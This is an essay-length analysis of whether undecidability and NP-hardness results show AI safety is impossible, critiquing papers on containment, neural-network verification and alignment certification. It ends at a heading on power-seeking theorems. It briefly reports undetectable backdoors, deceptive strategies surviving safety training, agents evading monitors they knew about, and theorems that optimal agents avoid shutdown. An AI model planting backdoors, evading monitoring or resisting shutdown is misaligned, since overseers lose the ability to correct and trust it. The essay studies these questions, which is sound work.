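The key step is a faster way to compute selected entries in the product of an N-by-D table and a D-by-N table. The main running-time bound for this step requires N to be at least D¹⁸. For D = 10, the first table would need 10¹⁸ rows. At that size, the method would save about 14 per cent compared with using one operation per entry of the full product, again ignoring constants.

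The theoretical effect was much larger, because many other results had assumed such an improvement was impossible. The evidence for that assumption included decades of failed attempts and proofs about restricted kinds of algorithm. For example, a 3SUM algorithm that learns about its input only by testing weighted sums of three numbers at a time needs about n² tests. The new algorithm works differently, so those proofs did not apply to it. Treating them as evidence about all algorithms was another case of applying a result about one architecture to all architectures.

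Researchers had also shown how to convert both 3SUM and shortest paths into a problem about finding triangles in sparse networks. They did this to argue that the triangle problem was hard, since a fast method for it would also solve the other two quickly. Claude then discovered a fast method for a lopsided version of the triangle problem, and slightly modified conversions turned it into faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths.

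The new method did not affect the *strong exponential-time hypothesis*, which held that no method for satisfiability with clauses of any length does substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments. But OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis in the same month, which also refuted the strong hypothesis because it implies the ordinary one. The strong hypothesis had been an important reason to believe that *orthogonal vectors*, the problem of deciding whether any two of n lists of 0s and 1s never have a 1 in the same place, takes about n² steps. The refutation does not provide a faster method for orthogonal vectors, but it removes the premise from the argument that no such method exists.

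## Undecidability proofs about AI safety

Undecidability proofs, such as Turing's proof about halting, do not depend on unproved assumptions, unlike many proofs that a problem takes a long time to solve. No faster algorithm or larger computer can overturn them either. Both facts make them an attractive starting point for arguments that nobody can ever make AI safe. The proofs in these arguments are mostly correct, but they concern a checker that has to judge every possible program, and people use them to draw conclusions about the few programs that actually get built or trained.

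### Rice's theorem

The most general of these results, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, is that every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable. A property is *semantic* if it depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input, so "doubles every number" qualifies but "has fewer than a hundred lines" does not. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it.

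Take doubling as an example, and suppose that a checker could recognise every program that doubles numbers. To find out whether a program T halts on an input I, one could write a new program that takes a number n and does the following:

1. It runs T on I, ignoring n.
2. If that run ends, it outputs 2n.

The new program doubles every number if T halts on I, and never outputs anything if T runs forever. A checker that could correctly decide whether the new program doubles every number would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for any other non-trivial semantic property. If programs that never answer have the property, step 2 uses a program that lacks it.

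Rice's theorem does not cover facts about how a program works. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Rice's theorem* gives the example of halting within five steps, which anyone can check by running the program for five steps.

### A program that does harm exactly when another program halts

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used the same method to study harm. They asked whether a program called Harm could take any program R and any input D, and decide whether running R on D would harm people. Their proof that it cannot has four steps:

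1. Suppose that Harm exists and always answers correctly.
2. For any program T and input I, write a program that runs T on I and then, if that run ends, carries out a routine that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody, because T is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world. The combined program is therefore harmful exactly when T halts on I.
4. Harm's verdict on the combined program would then reveal whether T halts. No program can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

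A more intelligent checker would not help. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that any machine must obey the laws of physics, and that physical processes probably cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. If so, even a superintelligence could not solve the halting problem.

But the proof rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake in either direction. The combined program contains a routine for harming people, and a cautious checker could reject any program in which it found one. It would be wrong about the combined program only when T runs forever, because then the harmful routine never starts. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this kind of caution by definition, because they count a machine as containable only if some strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise".

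They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. They state the theorem too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, when it covers only non-trivial semantic properties. Fox, who set out to extend their work, concludes that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral.

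The restriction matters because two programs with the same semantic properties can differ in safety. For example, two programs that control a car's brakes may give the same output for every input, but if one takes an hour to do so, only the other is safe. Whether a program always brakes within a thousand steps is decidable, because it can read only a limited amount of input in that time, which leaves finitely many cases to run. This objection does not apply to the proof about harm, which does not use Rice's theorem.

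### The assumption that a superintelligence can run every program

So far the result is about arbitrary programs. To reach a conclusion about superintelligence, meaning a system far more intelligent than any human, Alfonseca and colleagues add a premise, Assumption 2. They write that since a superintelligent program and the state of the world are "arbitrarily complex", the program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. This means it can run any program it receives as data. They also assume that it has at least one harmful operation available, and conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

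Assumption 2 is the bridge premise, and it is ambiguous. If it means only that the system can run every program, many harmless things satisfy it. An ordinary Python interpreter can run any program, given enough memory, and Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". But the third step of their proof relies on the simulation of T being harmless. The system causes harm only if it then does something harmful because T has halted, so the conclusion follows only if the system would do this for any T it received.

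Even one particular machine can pose an undecidable problem. Suppose a computer runs every program anyone sends it and can open the gates of a dam. No checker could sort all possible messages to this computer into harmful and harmless ones, but the computer can obviously do harm, because a one-line message could open the gates.

Alfonseca and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that, to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, a superintelligence would need the state of the world as its input and a Turing-complete programming language, meaning one that can express every program. They infer that *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification, would be useless because it works only for restricted classes of programs. But a language that can express every program can also express easily verified ones, and a system can work on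 a wide range of problems without running every program it is given.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar premise in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently expressive AI systems will behave unpredictably, and presume that general intelligence requires this expressiveness.

Alfonseca and colleagues use *busy beavers* to argue that the difficulty is practical. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts with a blank tape and halts after leaving at least as many symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of states. No program can identify busy beavers of every size, and in 2021 nobody had settled the question even for five states. AI systems are far larger, so Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that judging a superintelligence would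 be harder.

An online collaboration settled the five-state case of the busy beaver problem in 2024, but larger cases quickly become much harder. The comparison with AI also fails because size is a poor guide to how hard a program is to predict. Automatic tools have proved that whole Windows device drivers always finish their work, although a driver is far more complicated than a five-state Turing machine. Programmers wrote the drivers to finish, while the difficult five-state machines come from a list of every possible machine. The tools can also answer "unknown", which undecidability proofs do not allow.

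### The press release and the error rate

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves many questions open. They note that people have made progress on other undecidable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and write that a harm checker would at best have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They add that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that people would have the same practical confidence in superintelligence, but say that this question cannot be answered using computability theory.

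The press coverage omitted all of this. Two of the researchers worked at an institute of the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation. The society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, said it would be "fundamentally impossible to control a super-intelligent AI" and left out the error rate. The Next Web's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021) repeated that a containment algorithm is impossible to build. The headline of Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) gave the answer as "No".

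Alfonseca had made a much weaker claim to Synced's reporter: "It can be controlled in some cases, but not all." Alfonseca also predicted that full control of human-level AI would be impossible, and compared it to controlling a human being in all circumstances. People manage to live together without that kind of control over one another, although no single person has the power that a superintelligence might have.

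A small error rate may not be reassuring, because it depends on the distribution of programs being checked, and nobody knows what distribution future AI systems will come from. One wrong verdict could also be catastrophic. But having a checker that sometimes makes mistakes is very different from having no control. Some individual systems may even have a proof of safety, which has no error rate if its assumptions hold.

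### The reply from Cambridge

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Its central point is that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. Similarly, no procedure can predict what every program will do, but anyone can predict what a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops will do. Researchers have also verified much more complicated software, including an operating system.

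CSER responds to Assumption 2 by arguing that developers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want to solve are not arbitrary, and CSER doubts that a system that kept running arbitrary programs would deserve to be called superintelligent. People can also carry out any program in principle, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they do.

This is enough to show that the theorem doesn't imply that safe AI is impossible. However, CSER supports its argument with the claim that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle, which is too strong. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample to an open conjecture about whole numbers, and they will halt only if the conjecture is false. People can predict the outcome once someone settles the conjecture, but that may take centuries, and an AI system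 that does mathematics might run many such searches. Even so, this uncertainty is dangerous only if something harmful depends on the result.

Refuting a proof that AI safety is impossible does not show how to achieve it. CSER warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk, and it does not claim that AI systems will be easy to predict.

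### Systems that are aligned by design and always halt

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible way to design AI systems for verification. It assumes that there is already a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no verifier can determine for every AI system whether all its outputs would satisfy the judge. Melo and colleagues therefore propose starting from a finite stock of components that have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. This produces an infinite list of systems that are aligned by construction, although it leaves out others that may also be aligned.

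They also require the system always to halt. A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications. If its input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, so a program could run the network on every one and pass each result to the judge. Melo and colleagues describe the question as "decidable, though intractable".

A finite set of inputs can be too large to check exhaustively. One small CIFAR-10 photograph takes up 24,576 bits, so there are about 10^7398 possible inputs of that size. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as an example of a tractable scale, but 80 bits hold only ten characters of text, and a computer that checked a billion inputs a second would need about 38 million years to check all 2^80.

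Melo and colleagues accept that halting does not make a system aligned, but maintain that it makes alignment decidable. This is true only if the inputs also have a limited size. A participant in the online discussion *design implement and verify* gives a counterexample for unlimited inputs. An adding program receives two numbers, a and b, and runs another program, T, for a steps. If T has halted by then, the adding program returns a + b − 1. Otherwise it returns a + b. The adding program always halts, but it adds correctly on every input only if T never halts, which is undecidable in general.

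This program always halts, but it adds correctly for every input only if T runs forever. So no checker can decide, for every T, whether the program is correct. Melo and colleagues include the limit on input size when they discuss neural networks, but drop it when they generalise to all systems that always halt.

A program doesn't have to halt to be verified either. A traffic light controller should run indefinitely, and an engineer can check its handful of states one by one. Whether it behaves correctly is decidable because it has finitely many states and possible inputs. The same is true in principle of every real computer, as Melo and colleagues point out, but there are usually far too many states to check them all.

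### Whether a trained network counts as designed

The replies from CSER and from Melo and colleagues depend on someone having designed the system. Developers of a modern AI model choose the network's structure and training procedure, but training sets its billions of weights. Manuel Cebrian, one of Alfonseca's co-authors, said in the press release that some machines already perform important tasks without their programmers fully understanding how the machines learned them.

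Participants in *design implement and verify* disagreed about how much Rice's theorem matters. One argued that it does not prevent people from writing useful software, because they develop a program together with an understanding of why it works. On this view, there is no point in training an opaque network and trying to verify it afterwards. Another replied that "big neural nets" are not arbitrary programs either, because they have a great deal of structure that a verifier can use. They added that verification is possible if the verifier may answer "I don't know" in contrived cases.

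Both have a point, because "designed" can mean two things. One is that the builders fixed the system's structure, such as the number of layers and the size of the input. A trained network is designed in this sense, which is enough to make questions about a single pass through it decidable.

It can also mean that the builders know why the system behaves as it does. Programmers who know this can turn their reasoning into a proof, which lets them verify an operating system without trying every input. The developers of a trained network usually lack this knowledge, because knowing the number of layers tells them very little about what the weights do. CSER's observation that engineers routinely predict what their code will do is therefore weak evidence about trained networks. Even for a finite network, finding an exact answer can be NP-hard, so a decidable question may still be impractical to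 answer.

Melo and colleagues recognise this distinction. They note that alignment learned from human judgements of a model's answers, a common way to train language models, comes with no proof and may not extend to unfamiliar inputs. Their construction is a proposal for building a different kind of system, and it does not show that existing models are aligned or can be verified.

### Agents that run in a loop

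A single pass through a network always ends, but a language model needs many passes to write a reply. It continues until it produces a marker that ends the text, which might never happen, so developers set a maximum length. An *agent* adds another loop, in which the system acts on the model's output, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might not halt even if the model it uses always does.

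An agent can also lose the guarantee of alignment, because the judge examined only single outputs. For example, a judge that approves any bank transfer below £1,000 will approve a thousand such transfers in a row. Limiting the total number of steps restores the guarantee that the agent halts, but the judge still does not examine long sequences of outputs.

Agents also make Assumption 2 more realistic than it seemed in 2021. Many write and run programs, so AI systems that run code nobody has examined are now ordinary products. The theorem applies to a checker that has to judge every program an agent could write. But agents write programs for particular tasks, and few of these programs resemble the combined program in the proof. How often a checker would misjudge the programs agents actually write is an empirical question.

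### All finite structures and all self-modifications

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty elsewhere. The argument uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem about *finite structures*, which are finite collections of objects with relations between them. A map of towns and roads is one example. The sentence "every town has a road to some other town" is true of some maps and false of others, and a program can check it on any given map by going through the towns. Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can decide, for every sentence of this kind, whether it is true of all finite structures.

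The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any program T, one can write a sentence that is true only of structures that record a complete run of T, from its first step until it halts. Such a finite structure exists exactly when T halts, so the sentence's negation is true of every finite structure exactly when T runs forever. A program that could recognise all sentences true of every finite structure could therefore be used to recognise which programs run forever.

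Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can verify one fixed finite structure, but argues that an AI system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee covering every finite structure, because it could turn into any of them. This bridge premise is doubtful for real machines, because a data centre with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many different programs. There are far too many to check one by one, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not apply to a collection with a fixed size limit.

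Even if a guarantee had to cover structures of every size, Trakhtenbrot's theorem would not rule it out for a particular safety property, because the theorem is about a program that has to handle every sentence. People often prove a single statement about infinitely many finite structures, as in the standard proof that quicksort works for lists of every length.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that checking one fixed structure can be infeasible. In the worst case the problem is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes all of NP. His example is chess, which has a finite number of positions (about 10^44) but too many for anyone to search. He adds that only some specifications are this hard, and the hardness results for chess concern boards of growing size, so they do not establish how hard the ordinary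 board is.

The second half of the argument is about self-modification. Gumbau Mezquita represents it as a rule Φ that turns the text of any program into the text of a successor. Φ can be any computable rule that always produces a successor, however pointless the change. He then asks whether a program and its successor have the same status, meaning that both are safe or both are unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can answer this for every program if Φ meets three conditions:

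- what the successor computes depends only on what the original computes;
- at least one safe program has an unsafe successor;
- a program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of a program having the same status as its successor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that, under these conditions, no algorithm can predict whether a program already certified as safe will have a safe successor. He infers that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

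That conclusion does not follow, as his own example shows. There, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and Φ removes the program's answers to all inputs except 0, so the successor is always unsafe. Asking whether the two programs have the same status therefore amounts to asking whether the original is unsafe, which is undecidable. The undecidability comes entirely from not knowing whether the original is safe. If someone has already certified that it is, an algorithm can correctly predict that the successor will be unsafe without examining either program.

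The conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose a program is "safe" if it answers input 0, and its successor responds to each number n as the original responds to n + 1. A safe program then has a safe successor only if it also answers input 1, and no algorithm can determine for every safe program whether it does.

However, the proof does not show that AI systems will change themselves by rules like these. A chess program that keeps adjusting the value it gives to each piece, but always chooses from a list of legal moves, can keep changing how it plays without ever making an illegal move. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem may not apply when a system can make only a limited set of changes, although he thinks such a limit sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement. He also accepts that no general theorem can settle how a particular deployed system will develop.

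*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) makes more modest claims about a similar question. It studies automated checks that decide whether an AI system should adopt a proposed update, and it describes its basic theorem as close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. It also proves that searching for one good update among many proposals faces the same obstacle as judging every proposal. The paper shows that guarantees become possible when the check has a fixed computing budget, but they cover only the score that the check can measure within that budget. This score can rise with every update while the system's true performance falls.

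## The complexity of verifying a neural network

The *verification problem* is to decide whether any input in a given region makes a neural network break a specification, which is a list of linear inequalities that the outputs should satisfy. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from a photograph of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness scale at each pixel, and the specification might require "stop sign" to get the highest score. The problem is decidable, but an exact verifier must either produce a counterexample or prove that none exists, and this may take impractically long.

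Verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem, and several recent papers use that fact to argue that nobody can verify that an AI system is aligned. These papers usually treat the worst case as typical. A proof published in July 2026 closes part of the gap between the worst case and the typical case, but not the part that their argument depends on.

### Turning a formula into a network

Guy Katz and colleagues claimed in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for networks of rectified units. A rectified unit turns its total input s into relu(s) = max(s, 0). Sälzer and Lange corrected the original argument in 2021, and *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) credits them with the proof.

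The proof translates any 3-SAT formula into a network. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a simple version of the translation:

1. Each variable gets one input, v. Its "true" signal is 2v − 1 and its "false" signal is 1 − 2v, both cut off so that they stay between 0 and 1. If v is 1, the signals are 1 and 0. If v is 0, they are 0 and 1.
2. Each clause adds three signals and cuts the total off at 1. The clause "x or not-y or z" uses the true signals of x and z and the false signal of y.
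3. The output is the sum of all the clauses.

Two ReLU units perform each cut-off, because relu(s) − relu(s − 1) equals 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 1 when s is above 1.

When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Fractional inputs cannot raise the maximum, because if a clause is false after each input is rounded to 0 or 1, all three of its signals were already 0 before rounding. So with m clauses, the output reaches m if the formula is satisfiable and otherwise never exceeds m − 1. Proving that the output always stays below m − ½ is therefore equivalent to proving that no assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast exact verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

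Verification is also in NP, because a program can quickly check that a counterexample exists if it is given a list of which units are active. Once that list is fixed, the network computes a linear function, and linear programming finds a counterexample if there is one. The difficulty lies in the number of possible lists, which can double with each unit.

Alsmann and colleagues prove that verifying a neural network against linear specifications remains NP-complete when numbers are rounded to finite precision, as they are on real computers.

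### What verifiers can do

As in Blum and Rivest's proof about training, the hard instances encode arbitrary logical problems. Most instances are less contrived, and practical verifiers exploit this. They calculate a range for each unit's total input over the whole region. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit behaves linearly there, so the verifier needs to split only the remaining units into cases. When the region is small, there are often few remaining units.

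*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool in the latest competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. The tool proved 1,982 specifications and found counterexamples to 1,182. The runner-up, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months using Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. Even SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that looks for a counterexample and then tries to prove the specification without splitting cases, settled 1,551.

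These tools have improved a lot. One benchmark uses 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Verifying their properties originally took between seconds and days, and some attempts never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each property.

The 94 per cent is not an average-case result, because nobody drew the instances from a stated distribution. Participants vote on which benchmarks to include, and some proposers remove instances that a basic method can settle. The difficulty also depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites networks so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify, because fewer of their units are linear throughout the region.

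Verifiers also fail on networks that nobody designed to be hard to verify. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers using *certified training*, which aims to make networks provably robust, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per property, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time. For the most accurate classifier, 14 per cent of attempts ran out of time.

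The networks in the competition have between about 100 and 138 million weights. The largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, appears in only 18 instances, some of which involve changing a single pixel. One version of Meta's 2023 language model LLaMA 2 has about 500 times as many weights as VGGNet16. The benchmark for transformers, the design that language models use, contains two image classifiers with at most 76,000 weights each.

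In one benchmark about chatbot safety, a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The tools verify only a classifier with about 4,000 weights that reads those numbers, not the language model. Writing the specification is another obstacle. Linear inequalities can express "the score for 'stop sign' is the highest", but nobody knows how to use them to express "this reply will not help anyone commit a crime".

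### Adding random noise to the hard cases

Verification may succeed on benchmarks despite the NP-completeness proof because the proof's hard networks depend on weights that balance exactly, and a slight change to those weights would make verification easy. *Smoothed analysis*, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in the early 2000s, is a way to test such explanations. An adversary chooses any instance, and random noise then slightly alters its numbers. The *smoothed* running time is the average over the noise for the worst instance the adversary could have chosen. Spielman and Teng used this to explain why the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, is fast in practice although some contrived inputs make it extremely slow.

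*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that the same explanation fails for verification. The noise changes each weight and bias, originally between −1 and 1, by an independent amount drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. No exact verifier has a polynomial smoothed running time for every original network unless NP lies in BPP. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised program can solve quickly with a small chance of error, and most computer scientists believe that it does not contain all of NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs to each hidden unit.

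The proof needs formulas that are unsatisfiable by a wide margin. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. Soltanalian encodes these formulas in networks with four rectified units per clause, plus one unit for a technical condition. For m clauses, if the best assignment leaves u unsatisfied, the network's highest output is (m − u)/3, which is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 3m/10 for the others. The specification sets the limit halfway between these values, so noise has to move the output by at least m/60 to change the answer.

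The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, because the network has at most 14m + 4 weights and biases. Soltanalian's upper bound on this effect averages about 0.009m, roughly half of what it would take to change the network's answer. Since the total combines many independent changes, it is rarely far from its average. The probability that noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is about one in 3,000 for 64 clauses and negligible for 800.

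A fast verifier would now give a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem. The method would translate the formula into a network, add noise, and run the verifier with a time limit. The verifier's answer would almost always reveal which kind of formula it was.

The wide margin is essential. If the best assignment left only one clause unsatisfied, the output would have to move by just 1/6, however large the network was, and noise in thousands of weights could easily move it that far. Soltanalian checked this numerically by combining copies of a small network. Going from one copy to 128 reduced the tolerable noise by a factor of about 136 when only one copy contained an unsatisfied clause, but barely changed it when every copy did.

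This result refutes the claim that a small change to a hard network always makes it easy to verify. It does not show that trained networks are hard to verify, because the adversary still chooses the network before the noise is added. A slightly altered encoding of a logical formula does not resemble a network trained on photographs. Soltanalian makes the same point, and notes that fast methods may exist for networks with few inputs, with few units that need splitting, or with safety margins that come from training. The theorem also covers only exact verifiers. A tool that sometimes returns "unknown", or a test that bounds the probability of failure, could be fast without contradicting the theorem.

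### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility" for safe, highly capable AI. One is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete or, equivalently, that deciding whether any input causes harm is NP-complete. The proof turns a logical formula into a policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true under every assignment. Yao assumes that the AI system's architecture can represent any yes-or-no function on a given number of inputs.

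This assumption concerns what an architecture can represent. The conclusion is about the systems people build, so it also needs the premise that those systems are as hard to verify as a policy made from an arbitrary formula. Yao's theorem does not provide this premise.

Yao also maintains that allowing a few errors does not help. The theorem for this case requires the permitted error rate to be below the smallest nonzero error rate a policy could have. If a policy reads n yes-or-no inputs and all combinations are equally likely, that smallest rate is 1/2ⁿ. A tolerance below it allows no errors, so the theorem still applies only to perfect safety.

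According to Yao, high-stakes uses need an error rate of at most one in a billion, and this falls in the hard region "for any sufficiently complex system". But the hard region shrinks as the system grows. With 29 inputs, a single failing combination exceeds the tolerance, so the theorem applies, but a computer can test all 537 million combinations. With 30 inputs, one failing combination is within the tolerance, and the theorem no longer applies. If the inputs met in use can be sampled, about three billion random tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, whatever the complexity of the system. The difficulty would lie in running that many tests and recognising every failure, rather than in NP-hardness.

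Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case hardness may not matter in practice. Yao replies that capable AI systems, being powerful optimisers, will seek out the rare situations in which their safeguards fail, and that a single failure could be catastrophic. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) likewise argues that alignment research must limit worst-case outcomes, partly because adversaries will look for failures.

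This is a good reason to demand that a guarantee cover every input. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case over *networks and specifications*, not over the inputs to one network, so a system that must be safe on every input is not necessarily hard to verify. In the competition, α,β-CROWN often takes only minutes to complete a proof that covers every image in the region, including any that an attacker might find.

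The reply is stronger if whoever builds the system wants to defeat the verifier. Wurm describes a proof by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant a *backdoor* (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that no efficient program can detect. Wurm also proves that, if a common conjecture of complexity theory holds, finding certain kinds of trigger is harder in the worst case than checking robustness. An AI system that helped to design its successor might also make that successor difficult to inspect. In such cases worst-case hardness matters in practice, but the theorem does not establish that the builder is hostile, so that needs a separate argument.

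### No Certificate for Alignment

Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable all at once if alignment requires correct behaviour over an open-ended range of inputs. A procedure is *sound* if it never certifies a misaligned system, *complete* if it never rejects an aligned one, and *tractable* if it runs in polynomial time.

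Agarwal argues in part that no sound and complete verification procedure can be tractable. For systems that can run any program, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, but acknowledges that it does not strictly apply to deployed language models, which have limited context and finite precision. For these models, the argument relies on the NP-completeness of verification and the assumption that P differs from NP.

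Agarwal states this result for "any non-trivial alignment property", which is more than the NP-completeness proof shows. Giving a positive output when every input is 0 is a non-trivial property, since some networks have it and others do not, yet a single pass through the network can check it. A claim that an alignment property is hard to verify therefore needs a proof for that particular property.

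The rest of the argument is meant to hold even if P equals NP. Agarwal considers systems that take a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except when x lies between those values. A verifier that tries only finitely many inputs can miss this interval, and it must then give both systems the same verdict.

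This limit holds for a verifier that can only run the system and look at its outputs, such as an outside tester who can query a model but not see its weights. But Agarwal's definition of a verification procedure gives the verifier the system itself, including its parameters, so it can read θ and answer at once. The competition tools also use the weights, which is how they prove statements about infinitely many inputs.

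The argument would prove too much if it covered verifiers that read the weights. If P equalled NP, a program could exactly verify linear specifications for rectified networks in polynomial time, even over a region with infinitely many inputs. An argument that ruled out such a program without assuming that P differs from NP would therefore prove, in a few lines, that they differ.

Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. A simple range-calculation method certified up to 49 per cent of the region where the network was supposed to be safe, but was inconclusive for larger parts. Agarwal says this confirms the trilemma. But 32 hidden units divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each. A program could check every piece quickly and get an exact answer, so the experiment shows only that the simple method is imprecise.

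Agarwal's practical advice, which does not depend on these arguments, is that a safety claim should specify which of soundness, completeness and tractability it gives up, and what its guarantee does and does not cover. Agarwal also accepts that exact verification is practical for moderately sized components with a limited range of inputs.

Gumbau Mezquita extends the trilemma to fixed, finite environments, where verification can be PSPACE-hard. If P differs from PSPACE, no tractable procedure can give the right answer for every system and specification. A tractable procedure may still exist for the systems people want to use.

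### From hard verification to unsolvable alignment

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Katz, Yao and Agarwal to support the claim that alignment is not solvable. Großmann repeats Agarwal's conclusions without noting that the argument from finite observations applies only to verifiers that cannot read the weights. But Großmann is more careful than Yao or Agarwal about what the hardness results imply. Großmann writes that these are general worst-case results and "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify". Großmann also accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable under restricted conditions.

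Großmann defends the use of worst-case results by arguing that general guarantees must hold in rare and difficult cases as well as typical ones. This is right if "general" means that one procedure must certify any system anyone submits, and a regulator who wants such a procedure should take the theorems seriously. But a developer needs a guarantee for one system across all the conditions it will meet. Although verifying arbitrary systems is hard, the developer can choose a system for which that guarantee is easier to prove.

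Most of the support for Großmann's claim comes from empirical failures. Großmann cites experiments in which deceptive strategies survived safety training, and others in which monitoring became less reliable when AI agents knew about it. Another study found that fine-tuning models on descriptions of safety tests made them refuse harmful requests more often on such tests, which suggests that the scores can overstate a model's safety. These findings are good evidence that current methods do not guarantee alignment, but they do not rule out a future method that does.

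Großmann also argues against the suggestion that approximate alignment would be good enough, because even very rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and one failure may spread if AI systems can copy themselves. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 12 days. How much this matters depends on how harmful a typical failure is, and Yao assumes that each one is catastrophic. The argument shows why a high average score may be inadequate, but it would be just as strong if verification were easy.

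Certified training is a small example of developers choosing systems that are easier to verify. For one of Kaulen's networks, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 1.3 per cent of the properties. The network classified 57 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, and the verifier could certify its answers for 35 per cent. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 2/255, classified 84 per cent correctly and could be certified for 66 per cent, but the verifier ran out of time on 6.6 per cent of its properties. Even for small images in ten categories, requiring a stronger guarantee can greatly reduce accuracy.

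## Theorems that optimal agents tend to seek power

The theorems in this section concern what a very capable AI system would choose to do, whereas undecidability and hardness proofs concern whether people can check a system. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would adopt some of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, now called *instrumental convergence*. Critics replied that machines need not share the human desire for power.

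Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, they proved that, in many environments, most reward functions (rules that give each situation a numerical score) make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. To conclude from this that real AI systems will seek power, one must also assume that training picks goals more or less evenly from all these reward functions. Developers do not choose goals that way, so the inference from arbitrary goals to chosen ones has the same gap as the inference from arbitrary programs to designed ones.

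### Power as average achievable value

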